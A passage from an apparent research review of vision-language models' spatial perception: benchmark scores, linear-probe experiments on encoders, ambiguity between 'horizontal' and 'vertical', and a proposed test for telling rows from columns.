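| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | – | 97.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 96.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | – | 96.7 |
| Seed1.8 | 93.0 | – |
| Seed1.5-VL | 92.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3 | – |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) | 84.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | – | 79.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | – | 75.8 |

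Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both columns with scores 4.6 points apart, so small differences between models mean little. Scores can also change with the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reported a new record on this benchmark for o3 and o4-mini, which can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason, but OpenAI later updated o3's result because of a change to the system prompt.

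Size doesn't explain the improvement, since Qwen3.5-27B beats Qwen3-VL-235B by 17 points with about a ninth of the parameters. Qwen credits its newer models' progress partly to "early fusion" training on images and text together, but these models also reason at length by default before answering. Reasoning alone had not helped an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 72.75% in tests by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, while its reasoning version scored 71.59%. Developers may also have trained on similar drawings, which are easy to generate in any quantity. None of the published figures separates the seven tasks, so it is unclear how well the best models now count rows and columns.

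### A probe that succeeds where the model fails

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues first suspected that the models fail because the encoder processes the image without access to the question. The encoder therefore can't capture extra detail around the gap between two circles when the question is about that gap. If this were the cause, the encoder's features should lack the details needed for the answer.

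They checked this by probing two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters, with a SigLIP encoder) and Phi-3.5-vision (4.2 billion parameters, with a CLIP encoder). They averaged the features of all patches in each new drawing into one vector and trained linear classifiers on these vectors, using 8,880 training images for the two circles and 4,410 for the line intersections.

The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time on drawings they had not seen, on both tasks and for both encoders. Probes on the features after the connector were right at least 99.58% of the time. The complete models scored 33.14% and 37.78% on line intersections, where chance is 33.33%, and 73.21% and 83.63% on the circles. So neither the encoder nor the connector had discarded the gap between the circles, and the encoder's lack of access to the question doesn't explain the errors on these two tasks.

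The result is harder to interpret because a probe's success depends on the examples used to train it. A probe trained only on circles that barely overlapped or barely missed each other, with a distance of 5% of the diameter, was also perfect on circles that overlapped more or lay farther apart. A probe trained only on the wider distances did poorly on the close ones, even though the features were the same. A vision-language model has probably seen few questions about circles a few pixels apart. Like the second probe, it may have the information available but not have learned which small difference to use.

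The researchers also compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision that use the same type of 400-million-parameter encoder but language models of different sizes. The version with a 72-billion-parameter language model scored 45.92% on BlindTest, and the one with 0.5 billion parameters scored 18.82%, which is below chance. The researchers infer that the language model plays a major role in reading out what the encoder provides. This is reasonable, although identical encoders can diverge if developers train them further with different language models.

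### Copying a grid into a matrix

BlindTest questions can be answered with a word or a number, so a model can guess. Grid2Matrix, published by Zhang and colleagues in April 2026, makes guessing almost useless by asking for every cell in a grid. The model receives a 512 by 512 pixel image of a square grid of colored cells, along with a key such as white = 0, red = 1, blue = 2. It has to write out the matrix of numbers row by row, with no explanation or written reasoning. For grids in three colors, the table shows the percentage of grids copied perfectly, followed by the percentage of cells copied correctly.

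| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 65.6 | 0.0 / 41.5 | 0.0 / 33.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 100.0 | 94.3 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 64.4 | 0.0 / 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 100.0 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 47.3 / 84.3 | 0.0 / 35.0 |

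GPT-5-mini copied nearly every 6 by 6 grid perfectly but no 9 by 9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.3% on 9 by 9 grids but failed on every 20 by 20 grid. The stronger models of each family stayed accurate on larger grids. Gemini 3 Pro made no errors at 12 by 12 and copied almost half of the 20 by 20 grids perfectly.

At 12 by 12, Gemini 3 Flash got 99.2% of cells right, and its errors were concentrated in a minority of copies. If they had been scattered independently over the cells, only 0.992¹⁴⁴, or 31%, of its copies would have been perfect, but 69.7% were. Gemini 3 Pro shows the same pattern at 20 by 20, where 47.3% of its copies had no errors and the rest averaged only about 70% of cells correct. A model that usually reads cells correctly but occasionally loses its place would produce results like these. If it skipped a row halfway down and read everything else correctly, the lower half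 of its matrix would be off by one row and match the grid only by chance, giving a score of 67%.

GPT-5-mini got 0.0% of cells right on 32-by-32 grids, which can't be a failure of vision, since random guessing gets a third of them right. Zhang and colleagues gave a zero to any answer that their program couldn't convert into a matrix of the right size, and they capped answers at 2,048 tokens. If each number and each comma takes one token, a 32-by-32 matrix needs about 2,048 tokens even without its brackets. Scores on the largest grids may therefore be a poor measure of perception.

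The researchers also tested smaller open models and trained probes on their encoders. The table gives the percentage of cells right.

| Three-color grids | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own copy, 4 × 4 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Model's own copy, 6 × 6 | 98.1 | 71.2 |
| Model's own copy, 9 × 9 | 64.8 | 40.0 |
| Model's own copy, 12 × 12 | 35.6 | 35.0 |
| Probe, 20 × 20 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
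| Probe, 32 × 32 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Probe, 48 × 48 | 98.8 | 72.3 |
| Probe, 64 × 64 | 69.3 | 54.8 |

(The paper also reports that Qwen3-VL-8B copied no 4 by 4 grid perfectly. That can't be right if it got 96.6% of cells, because one error in each grid of sixteen would already lower the figure to 93.75%.)

Both models' copies of 12-by-12 grids are close to random, while the probes recover 32-by-32 grids, which have seven times as many cells. At that size, InternVL's probe got every test grid completely right. Qwen's got 96.2% of them completely right, and its cell accuracy rounds to 100%.

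### Cells that straddle patch borders

Both encoders divide these images into a 32 by 32 array of patches, so a 32 by 32 grid has one cell per patch. Qwen's probe was more accurate on this grid than on a 20 by 20 grid, whose cells don't line up with the patches. With ten colors, it got 0.03% of cells wrong at 32 by 32 and 0.51% at 20 by 20. With three colors, it recovered every cell in 96.2% of the 32 by 32 grids and 75.1% of the 20 by 20 grids. InternVL's probe made no errors at either size.

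In a 20 by 20 grid, each cell is 25.6 pixels wide, and a patch border falls every 16 pixels. The first cell in a row covers one whole patch and 60% of the next. The third cell runs from pixel 51.2 to pixel 76.8, which covers 80% of one patch and 80% of another, so no patch contains only that cell's color. The encoder has to represent such a cell with features that also describe its neighbors.

Zhang and colleagues sorted cells by whether they lie inside a patch, touch a border from within, or cross it, horizontally and vertically. In grids of around 64 by 64, accuracy fell step by step from cells that lie inside a patch in both directions to cells that cross a border in both. This explains why the probes did worse on the 64 by 64 grid, which fits the patches exactly, than on some slightly misaligned grids, such as 62 by 62 or 65 by 65. In the 64 by 64 grid, four cells share each patch equally,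 so none dominates it. In a 62 by 62 grid, some cells fall in the middle of a patch and take up about half its width, while the neighbors on either side split the rest. The middle cells are easier to recover and raise the average.

Part of the border effect may come from the probe. To match an N by N grid, the probe resizes the 32 by 32 feature map by blending neighboring patches, then applies the same small classifier to every cell. It needs no blending only when the grid is also 32 by 32. At 64 by 64, the classifier also gets no direct information about which quarter of a patch to read, so the features might contain all four colors in a form this probe can't use. The probe probably isn't the only cause, though, since the AllSpark Team also found weaker contrast in objects cut by token borders when they measured the vectors directly.

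Patch borders don't explain why the models fail on 9 by 9 or 12 by 12 grids. Cells in those grids are 57 and 43 pixels wide, so each covers several times the area of a patch, and the probes make few errors even with cells a third as large.

### Where the copies go wrong

The errors in the copies follow the order of writing and do not match the places where the probes err. They should match if the answers failed because of what the encoder loses. In both open 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy declines toward the right and bottom of the grid, then recovers slightly in the last rows. GPT-5-mini remains fairly accurate only in the top-left corner, where the matrix begins. GPT-5.2's errors at 20 by 20 form horizontal stripes, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the jump from the end of one row to the start of the next. Gemini 3 Flash differs from the others, making most of its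 errors in the top and bottom rows.

The probes' errors depend on patch borders and on fixed weak spots. Qwen's encoder has several regions where the probe does worse regardless of grid size or number of colors, and many of them were already in the original SigLIP 2 encoder.

The effect of adding colors is further evidence that the encoder isn't what limits the copies. Going from three colors to ten lowered the accuracy of Qwen's probes at 48 by 48 from 72.3% to 54.4%. But the complete model's accuracy at copying 6 by 6 grids rose from 69.6% to 82.2%, even though the chance level fell from 33% to 10%. The researchers suggest that varied colors give the model landmarks that help it keep its place. Words in BlindTest's grids could help for the same reason. At 9 by 9, however, Qwen's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 34.0% with more colors, though it was further above chance.

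Results also varied by color. The probes recovered white most easily, but once the grids became too large for the models to copy reliably, white was among the first colors the models got wrong. The researchers think the language model has learned to treat white as background because it usually is in documents, charts and screenshots.

A better encoder didn't guarantee better copies either. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 38B model has a larger encoder than the 14B model (6 billion parameters compared with 300 million) and higher probe accuracy at 64 by 64 (73.3% compared with 69.3%). But it copied 12 by 12 grids less accurately (39.6% compared with 46.2%). Copying accuracy also differed between models with the same type of encoder. Qwen3-VL-32B got 62.4% of cells right at 12 by 12, while the 8B model got 35.0%.

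### How far the evidence implicates the language model

Zhang and colleagues call the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's "digital agnosia", after a neurological condition in which people can see an object but can't recognize it. They conclude that lost visual information doesn't fully explain the failures. The evidence supports that conclusion well and is hard to reconcile with the view that the encoder is the main bottleneck. But it doesn't show that the language model is incapable of reading the layout, because the comparison favors the probe in several ways.

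The researchers trained the probe on 8,000 grids of the same kind they tested it on, whereas the vision-language model had only its general training and a short instruction. Their program also gives the probe each cell's location by lining up the features with the grid, so the probe only has to name a color. The language model has to find each cell among 256 visual tokens, read its color, look up the color's number, and write that number in the right place. A person who sees a 20 by 20 grid clearly might still skip a row when copying it by hand. A fairer test would train the language model on the same 8,000 grids while leaving the encoder unchanged, or ask for the color of one specified cell at a time.

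BlindTest complements Grid2Matrix because its answers are one word long, so a model can't lose its place while writing them. Two small models counted line intersections at or barely above chance even though probes found the answer in their features, so long outputs can't be the only problem. But these probes, too, were trained on thousands of examples that the models didn't get, and they covered only two of BlindTest's seven tasks.

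The connector may also cause errors on dense grids. The Grid2Matrix probes can't detect any loss there because they read the features before the connector merges them into fewer tokens. BlindTest's probes found no loss after the connector, but they tested only a yes-or-no question and a count of up to two.

One Grid2Matrix result suggests that language models can sometimes use fine detail. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoders inside finished vision-language models with the original encoders that developers started from. At 32 by 32, a probe on the original SigLIP 2 encoder got 75.4% of cells right, compared with 100.0% for the version inside Qwen3-VL-8B. At 48 by 48, accuracy for InternVL's smaller encoder rose from 70.9% to 98.8%. Joint training adjusts an encoder to improve the language model's answers, so it would have been unlikely to preserve more detail if the language model could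 never use it. The researchers name the charts, tables and documents in the training data as a likely cause of the gains, along with changes to Qwen's position code. The language model may therefore read fine layout well in familiar formats but fail to apply the same skill to a bare grid of colors.

### Models compared with their own encoders

*Blinded by Language*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, compared vision-language models with their own encoders on a range of ordinary vision tasks. The complete models were 10–15% less accurate than the encoders alone at recognizing objects, but considerably better at counting and understanding relations. According to the paper, part of the loss in recognition comes from how the answers are scored. A vision-language model replies in free text, so it can recognize an object correctly and still be marked wrong for ignoring the requested format.

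The gains in counting and relations are compatible with the probe results because the comparisons use different standards. A probe measures what can be extracted from the features after training on the task. An encoder such as CLIP, used alone, is usually tested by its caption score, which can miss a layout that its features contain. A vision-language model can easily beat that score, as LLaVA-1.5 did on the What'sUp photographs, and still fall well short of a probe, as Phi-3.5-vision and LLaVA-OneVision did on line intersections.

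## Telling horizontal from vertical arrangement

Counting the rows of a grid requires identifying which way a row runs. This ability is hard to test because "horizontal" and "vertical" can each describe several properties of the same picture. A model may perceive the picture correctly but apply the word to the wrong property.

### Two words for three properties

If a tester shows three flat bars centered one above another, with the longest at the bottom, and asks whether the picture is horizontal or vertical, both answers are defensible. Each bar is horizontal, but the bars are arranged in a vertical column. The picture also has a vertical axis of symmetry, since it looks the same after a left–right flip.

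The direction of a single line is the least ambiguous of these properties. Arrangement becomes confusing when the elements have their own direction, as the bars do. Symmetry is more confusing because people name it in two opposite ways. Some call the letter A vertically symmetrical because its axis is vertical, while others call it horizontally symmetrical because a horizontal flip leaves it unchanged. Alignment has the same problem, since some drawing programs use "vertical alignment" for moving objects up or down into a horizontal row.

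A wrong answer can therefore come from the eye or from the word. Suppose a model correctly tells a row from a column with probability s, and then picks the word that fits what it perceived with probability w. If the two steps are independent, it answers correctly when both succeed or both fail:

accuracy = s · w + (1 − s) · (1 − w)

The formula treats s and w alike, so a score of 82% could mean that the model perceives the arrangement perfectly but sometimes confuses the words, or that it knows the words perfectly but sometimes misperceives the arrangement. A score well below 50%, however, is evidence that the model distinguishes the two arrangements, because a model that can't perceive the arrangement has s = 0.5 and scores 50% however well it knows the words. A model that perceives the arrangement perfectly but always swaps the words scores 0%.

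### Lines inside letters

*GlyphPattern* (Wu, Kim and Anderson, 2024) tests how well models connect visual patterns with descriptions of them. The patterns and descriptions came from an online game in which players picked out some characters of an unfamiliar writing system and described what set them apart. To confirm a description, the player had to use it to find the same characters again at least three minutes later.

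The benchmark has 318 of these rules, from 40 writing systems. Wu and colleagues drew each one in three styles, which makes 954 items. Depending on the style, the characters that fit the rule are red among black ones, to the right of a dashed line, or inside a circle. The model chooses among four descriptions, so chance is 25%. GPT-4o scored close to chance when it received only the answer options and an empty image, so the options alone provided little information about the correct answer.

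With the real images, GPT-4o chose the right description 55.6% of the time, more than any of the other seven models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 47.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score to 50.0%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have largely overcome the errors earlier models made on BlindTest and may do much better here too.

Some rules concern vertical lines within the characters, and others horizontal lines. Wu and colleagues estimated how much each kind of rule changed accuracy compared with rules outside their common categories, adjusting for style, length and writing system. They describe the method as logistic regression, but the coefficients match plain differences in accuracy. For example, GPT-4o's coefficient for the color style is 0.06, and the model scored 6.3 percentage points higher with colors than with circles. The table therefore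 gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Vertical-line rules | Horizontal-line rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +19 | −23 | 42 |
| Molmo-7B-D | +23 | −19 | 42 |
| Idefics2 | +28 | −10 | 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +28 | −8 | 36 |
| Molmo-7B-O | +14 | −19 | 33 |
| Idefics3 | +12 | −10 | 22 |
| InstructBLIP | +6 | −9 | 15 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | +4 | −3 | 7 |

All eight models did better on vertical lines than on horizontal ones, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. Some of the difference may come from noise or from the choice of items. The standard errors for GPT-4o and Gemini are about 11 points. The models' results are also not independent, because they all answered the same questions. If the horizontal-line rules happened to come with more tempting wrong options, every model would score lower on them. InstructBLIP shows a gap of 15 points even though its overall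 score of 24.1% is no better than guessing.

These figures concern the direction of strokes inside a character, not whether a model can tell a row of characters from a column.

### Descriptions that a swap would correct

Wu and colleagues also had the two best models write descriptions after showing them three examples. A description counted as valid only if it was true of every character in the chosen group and false of all the others. GPT-4o wrote valid descriptions for 15.9% of images and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 8.4%.

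Many of the wrong descriptions would have been right if "horizontal" were swapped with "vertical", or "left" with "right". The researchers suggest that the models struggle with relative spatial words or lose spatial information while processing the image.

The observation fits both explanations. A model that detects that the characters differ in the direction of a line, but can't identify which direction, will write the wrong word about half the time, and swapping the words will correct each of those errors. Wu and colleagues don't report how many descriptions of this kind were right as written or how many were reversed. If the two numbers were about equal, the model was probably guessing the direction, but if most descriptions were reversed, it distinguished the directions and mixed up the words.

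Their examples include clearer cases of each type of error. In one item, GPT-4o correctly identified the four characters outside the group when color marked the difference. But when a circle marked it, GPT-4o listed all 22 characters of the script as inside the circle, so it had misread the picture. In another, it recognized that the red characters contained loops but rejected the correct description, "exactly one closed end", because it misinterpreted the phrase.

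The wording of the symmetry rules could easily cause an error by itself. One correct description in GlyphPattern is "symmetrical around a vertical axis". An answer option in another item is "horizontal symmetry", which GPT-4o explained as looking the same after a horizontal flip. By that definition the two phrases describe the same property, but someone who names symmetry by its axis would read "horizontal symmetry" as symmetry around a horizontal axis.

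### Bongard's puzzles

The puzzles in Mikhail Bongard's book *Pattern Recognition* help to separate perceiving a property from thinking of it. Each puzzle shows six simple black-and-white diagrams on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state what distinguishes the two groups. Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave all 100 puzzles to eight models from 2024. They set four tasks:

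- state the two rules from the twelve diagrams
- choose the correct pair of rules from a list of 100, or of 10
- sort each diagram separately, once the prompt has named the two concepts
- propose 20 pairs of rules, one of which should be correct

GPT-4o graded the written rules. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 91% of the cases checked.

OpenAI's o1 solved 43 of the 100 puzzles on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 25 each. When o1 had only ten rules to choose from, it solved 91. Wüst and colleagues also recruited people online, and 20 of them provided usable answers to 99 puzzles. They solved 47% on average, little more than o1, though the best participant solved 68 puzzles. The gap was much larger on puzzles that the researchers classed as spatial, where people solved 46% and o1 solved 17%.

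The human average probably understates what people can do. In a laboratory study by Depeweg and colleagues, five people solved 42 of 49 puzzles on average. Wüst and colleagues' participants solved 20 of the first 49. They could skip a puzzle at any time, while the laboratory study made people wait two minutes.

In problem 7, the shapes are vertical in one group of diagrams and horizontal in the other. In problem 8, a shape lies toward the right of each diagram in one group and toward the left in the other.

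| Task | Problem 7: vertical or horizontal | Problem 8: right or left |
|---|---|---|
| State the rules (eight models, three attempts each) | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Choose from 100 pairs of rules (eight models, three attempts each) | 16 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Include the correct pair among 20 proposals | 7 of 8 models | 0 of 8 models |
| Sort single diagrams, given the concepts | 94–100% correct | 94–100% correct |
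| People who stated the rules | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The models sorted the diagrams of both puzzles almost perfectly when they were given the concepts. They could therefore perceive whether a shape was vertical or horizontal, or on the left or right, and they understood the words. But in problem 8 they couldn't recognize that position was the relevant feature, and instead suggested features such as distorted shapes, curved lines and symmetry. No model proposed a left–right rule, although the instructions for proposing rules gave an example about shapes in the upper or lower half of a diagram.

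The layout of the sheet may have made problem 8 harder. The shapes in the left-hand group lie on the right of their diagrams, so each shape is on the left of the sheet but on the right of its own diagram. To test the effect of the layout, Wüst and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude the twelve diagrams as separate images, which barely changed how many puzzles the models solved overall. The layout is therefore unlikely to explain most failures, though it may still have mattered in problem 8.

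Problem 7, like most of the GlyphPattern rules about lines, concerns the direction of a single shape. Problem 66, as usually described, contrasts unconnected circles in a horizontal line with unconnected circles in a vertical one, so it is about arrangement. The models did much worse at sorting single diagrams on Problem 66. GPT-4o and o1 got 83% right, Claude 78%, and the other five between 25% and 64%, where chance is 50%. Only o1 ever picked the correct rules from the list of 100.

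This contrast suggests that arrangement was harder for these models than direction, but one puzzle isn't enough to establish this. The puzzle also requires ignoring the connected circles, a step that problem 7 doesn't have. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 25% looks as if it swapped "horizontal" and "vertical", but someone guessing at random would get three or fewer of the twelve diagrams right about 7% of the time.

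Problem 55 shows that "left" can be ambiguous too. The rule depends on whether a circle lies to the left or right of a notch in a larger figure, as seen from inside that figure. No model got more than half of the diagrams right. Their answers closely matched the circle's side of the diagram, so they may have used the viewer's left instead of the figure's. Or they may have understood the question but failed to imagine the view from inside.

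Like GlyphPattern's scores, these are now out of date. They would also be hard to update with the same puzzles, because the diagrams and solutions are on the web and may be in newer models' training data.

### Fourteen models and a blank image

The experiments so far used letters and abstract shapes. In photographs, expectations about the objects also affect answers, more for vertical relations than for horizontal ones. The blank-image results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy on "above" and "below" was the same without the picture, come from a comparison of 14 models by Liao and colleagues. According to a summary by Cui, Yang and colleagues, every capable model read horizontal relations from the image but relied largely on prior expectations for vertical ones. But when the same study used simple tabletop scenes, answers of "on" and "under" did follow the image.

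The tabletop result rules out the simplest interpretation, that models can't perceive vertical relations, and the Bongard experiments are further evidence against it. When Wüst and colleagues asked whether a triangle or a circle was on top, the models were right for 89–100% of the diagrams. Triangles and circles have no usual vertical order, so the models couldn't have relied on a prior.

A model could even perceive both directions equally well and still produce the results of the blank-image study. Suppose it combines its expectation with the visual evidence by multiplying odds:

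odds of an answer = prior odds × strength of the visual evidence

Most objects are as likely to be on the left of another as on the right, so the prior odds for left and right are about 1 to 1, and visual evidence that favors the correct side by 4 to 1 decides the answer. Suppose instead that a photograph shows a lamp under a table, and the model's prior odds are 9 to 1 that a lamp is above a table. The same strength of evidence leaves the odds at 9 to 4 in favor of "above", so the model still gives that answer. It would answer correctly if the prior were weaker than 4 to 1, or if the arrangement were easy enough to see that the evidence was stronger than 9 to 1.

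Tabletop scenes probably have both advantages. What'sUp, for example, shows its furniture pairs in all four arrangements, so any expectation about a pair is wrong for some of the photographs. Unlike "above", "on" also implies that one object supports the other, and the contact between them is visible in the picture. Cui, Yang and colleagues warn against attributing such contrasts to the vertical direction itself, because What'sUp's vertical questions are about support, while its horizontal ones are about two separate objects.

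Their own 2026 accuracy figures show no general weakness in the vertical direction. On CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 89.5% of the up–down questions right, almost the same as its left–right score. On What'sUp, it got 98.1% of the up–down questions right and 85.0% of the left–right ones. But high accuracy doesn't show that a model read the answer from the image. In the mirror experiment, reversing the encoder's position code changed fewer up–down answers than left–right ones on CV-Bench.

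Cui, Yang and colleagues also flipped the What'sUp photographs. After a left–right flip, three small models kept their original answer to at most 4% of the left–right questions. After a top-to-bottom flip, they kept it for 28–50% of the on–under questions. A prior could explain this, but so could the meaning of "on". In an upside-down photograph of a cup on a table, the cup is lower in the picture, but the table still appears to support it. "On" is therefore arguably correct, although the scoring treats "under" as the right answer. The researchers mention this possibility and note that they hadn't told the models to answer by position in the image.

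### A test for rows and columns

None of these experiments tests only whether models confuse rows with columns. GlyphPattern tests strokes and symmetry, Bongard's puzzles also require finding a rule, and expectations about objects can affect answers about the photographs. A small test with drawn shapes could avoid all three problems.

Each image would show three identical shapes in a single line on a square white canvas. A full grid wouldn't work, because it contains rows and columns at once. The tester would vary four things:

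- the arrangement (row or column)
- the shape (disc, square, flat bar or upright bar)
- the gap between neighboring shapes (16, 48 or 96 pixels)
- the place of the group on the canvas (ten positions)

This gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 240 images, which form 120 pairs. Each pair consists of a row image and the same image turned by 90 degrees into a column, so both have the same number of black pixels, the same gaps and the same total length. The shapes turn too, so a row of flat bars becomes a column of upright ones. In some positions, patch borders should cut through the shapes, so that neither arrangement benefits from a better fit with the grid.

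The bars test whether a model applies "horizontal" and "vertical" to the arrangement or to the individual elements. In a row of flat bars both are horizontal, but in a row of upright bars the arrangement is horizontal and the elements are vertical. A model that answers correctly for discs but calls a row of upright bars "vertical" is probably describing the individual bars.

The tester would then ask about every image in three wordings: "row" or "column", "arranged horizontally" or "arranged vertically", and "side by side" or "one above another". Each wording would appear with its two options in both orders, for a total of 1,440 questions. The tester would use pair scoring, matching each row with its corresponding column. With 120 pairs for each wording and order, the standard error at the chance level of 25% is about 4 points, small enough to detect any serious problem. The tester would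 also ask the same questions about a blank canvas to check whether the model favors one answer regardless of the image.

Two further checks would separate the eye from the word. One uses no image. The tester gives the model three pairs of coordinates, such as (100, 256), (200, 256) and (300, 256), and asks whether the points form a row or a column. The other avoids the words. The model sees two images with different shapes and says whether the arrangement is the same in both, which is true half the time. If it perceives each arrangement correctly with probability s, and its errors on the two images are independent, its accuracy is

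matching accuracy = s² + (1 − s)²

Suppose a model scores 18% on "row" or "column" and 82% on matching. The second figure gives s = 0.9. Putting that into the earlier formula gives 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.18, so w = 0.1. The model perceives the arrangement nine times out of ten and then usually picks the wrong word. (The equation for matching also allows s = 0.1, but a model that always perceives rows as columns and one that always swaps the words would behave identically.)

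| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Far below 50% in one wording, high in the others and on matching | The model has that pair of words reversed |
| Errors mainly when the bars' direction conflicts with their arrangement | The model applies the word to the elements |
| The same answer to both images of a pair, matching the answer to the blank canvas | A prior decides the answer |
| Errors mainly at the smallest gap, in every wording | The model loses detail between nearby shapes |
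| About 50% in every wording and on matching | The language model can't use the arrangement, or never receives it |

The last pattern would need a follow-up, because a model may fail to compare two images even when it perceives each arrangement correctly. A probe trained on the encoder's features for the same 240 images could show whether those features encode the arrangement, provided the tester kept some shapes and positions out of the probe's training.

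## Why models pass some layout tests and fail others

By the start of 2026, the leading vision-language models could answer nearly every question about the household photographs in What'sUp, on which CLIP had scored close to chance. In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and the large Qwen models scored near the maximum. Most of the models they tested scored above 90%, compared with 46.8% for the 2023 model BLIP2. They concluded that modern models have "largely solved" basic spatial relations in a single image.

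In July 2026, however, none of sixteen leading models reached 60% on PerceptionBench, a benchmark of basic visual skills by Lin, Xie and colleagues. Kimi (2026), the developer that built the benchmark in-house, compared five models on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%.

Each What'sUp picture shows two familiar objects and little else, and the model only has to choose a preposition. PerceptionBench covers ten skills, some of which, such as reading text, have little to do with layout. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists results by skill from the official leaderboard as of September 21, 2026. The table shows the results, in percent, for the four skills closest to layout.

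| Model | Visual relations | Localization | Comparison | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.7 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 59.1 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.9 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 59.1 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 56.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 56.1 | 52.9 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 57.6 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

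GPT-5.6 Sol did better on all four of these skills than on the benchmark as a whole, so the overall score somewhat understates its grasp of layout. But its 69.7% on visual relations is still far below the scores on What'sUp. All eight models were worse at counting than at visual relations, which suggests that the number of objects in a picture matters.

### Many elements

A model can be equally good at reading every part of a picture and still do much worse on a picture with more parts. Suppose it places each element correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and the answer requires n correct elements:

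accuracy = pⁿ

With p = 0.97, the model places two objects correctly 94% of the time, which is enough for a high score on What'sUp. It places twenty correctly 54% of the time and fifty only 22% of the time. The same accuracy per object can therefore produce a high score on one test and a low score on another. Real errors aren't independent (in Grid2Matrix they were concentrated in a minority of the copies), so the formula is only a rough guide to how fast accuracy falls as objects are added.

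*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) tests seven visual skills using program-generated pictures of controlled complexity. Humans answered 95.83% of the questions correctly, while the best models averaged below 50%. The paper reports that this gap widened drastically with complexity, although complexity in these tasks includes more than the number of elements.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 388 questions of 22 types to test skills that people acquire early in life. The researchers took example tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar images. They discarded images that required much reading or cultural knowledge, and two experts checked every answer. Sixteen adults with university degrees scored 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%.

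Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, took a 20-question version in a single class period. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, and most other models scored well below the three-year-olds. A gap of 20 percentage points is only four questions on this version, so the comparison with children is much less precise than the one with adults.

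Many of the 22 types require reasoning in three dimensions or completing a pattern. The table shows percentage scores for types that mainly concern flat layout.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Same Patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| Find the Same | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Lines Observation | 100.0 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 |
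| Metro Map | 91.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 5.6 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Connect the Lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |

The counting questions fit the explanation above, since a single missed pattern makes the answer wrong. But the lowest scores in the table are for finding identical shapes and following lines, so the number of elements can't be the only difficulty.

### Following a line

In one "Connect the Lines" question, three tangled lines lead from pieces of trash to colored bins. Gemini 3 Pro described a route for each line, but it switched lines at the crossings and mixed up two of the bins. A model has to follow each line through the crossings to answer correctly, because locating the trash and the bins doesn't show which ones are connected.

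Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, isolated the ability to follow a line by using drawings of a circuit board whose wires lead to labeled components. The model has to say which component is connected to a given port. In one version each wire had its own color, in another the wires shared five colors, and in the third all the wires were the same color. A model can find the answer by matching the colors at the two ends if each wire has its own color, but if all the wires are the same color, it has to follow the wire or guess.

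The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 27% on the single-color version, although it did much better on BlindTest. Guessing would score about 16%. (The paper gives 14.3%, which is the chance for a drawing with seven components, the average, but drawings have between four and ten.) Nearly every model improved when each wire had its own color. A human tester scored 99.5% on the five-color version.

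Berman and Deng also estimated that, in the single-color version, each additional crossing cut the odds of a correct answer by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% for o4-mini and 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When each wire had its own color, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant for any of the three. We would expect this pattern if these models trace the wires and sometimes lose them at crossings, but Berman and Deng consider the evidence inconclusive because accuracy was so low. For most of the weaker models, crossings made no clear difference, which suggests that they were guessing from color or position.

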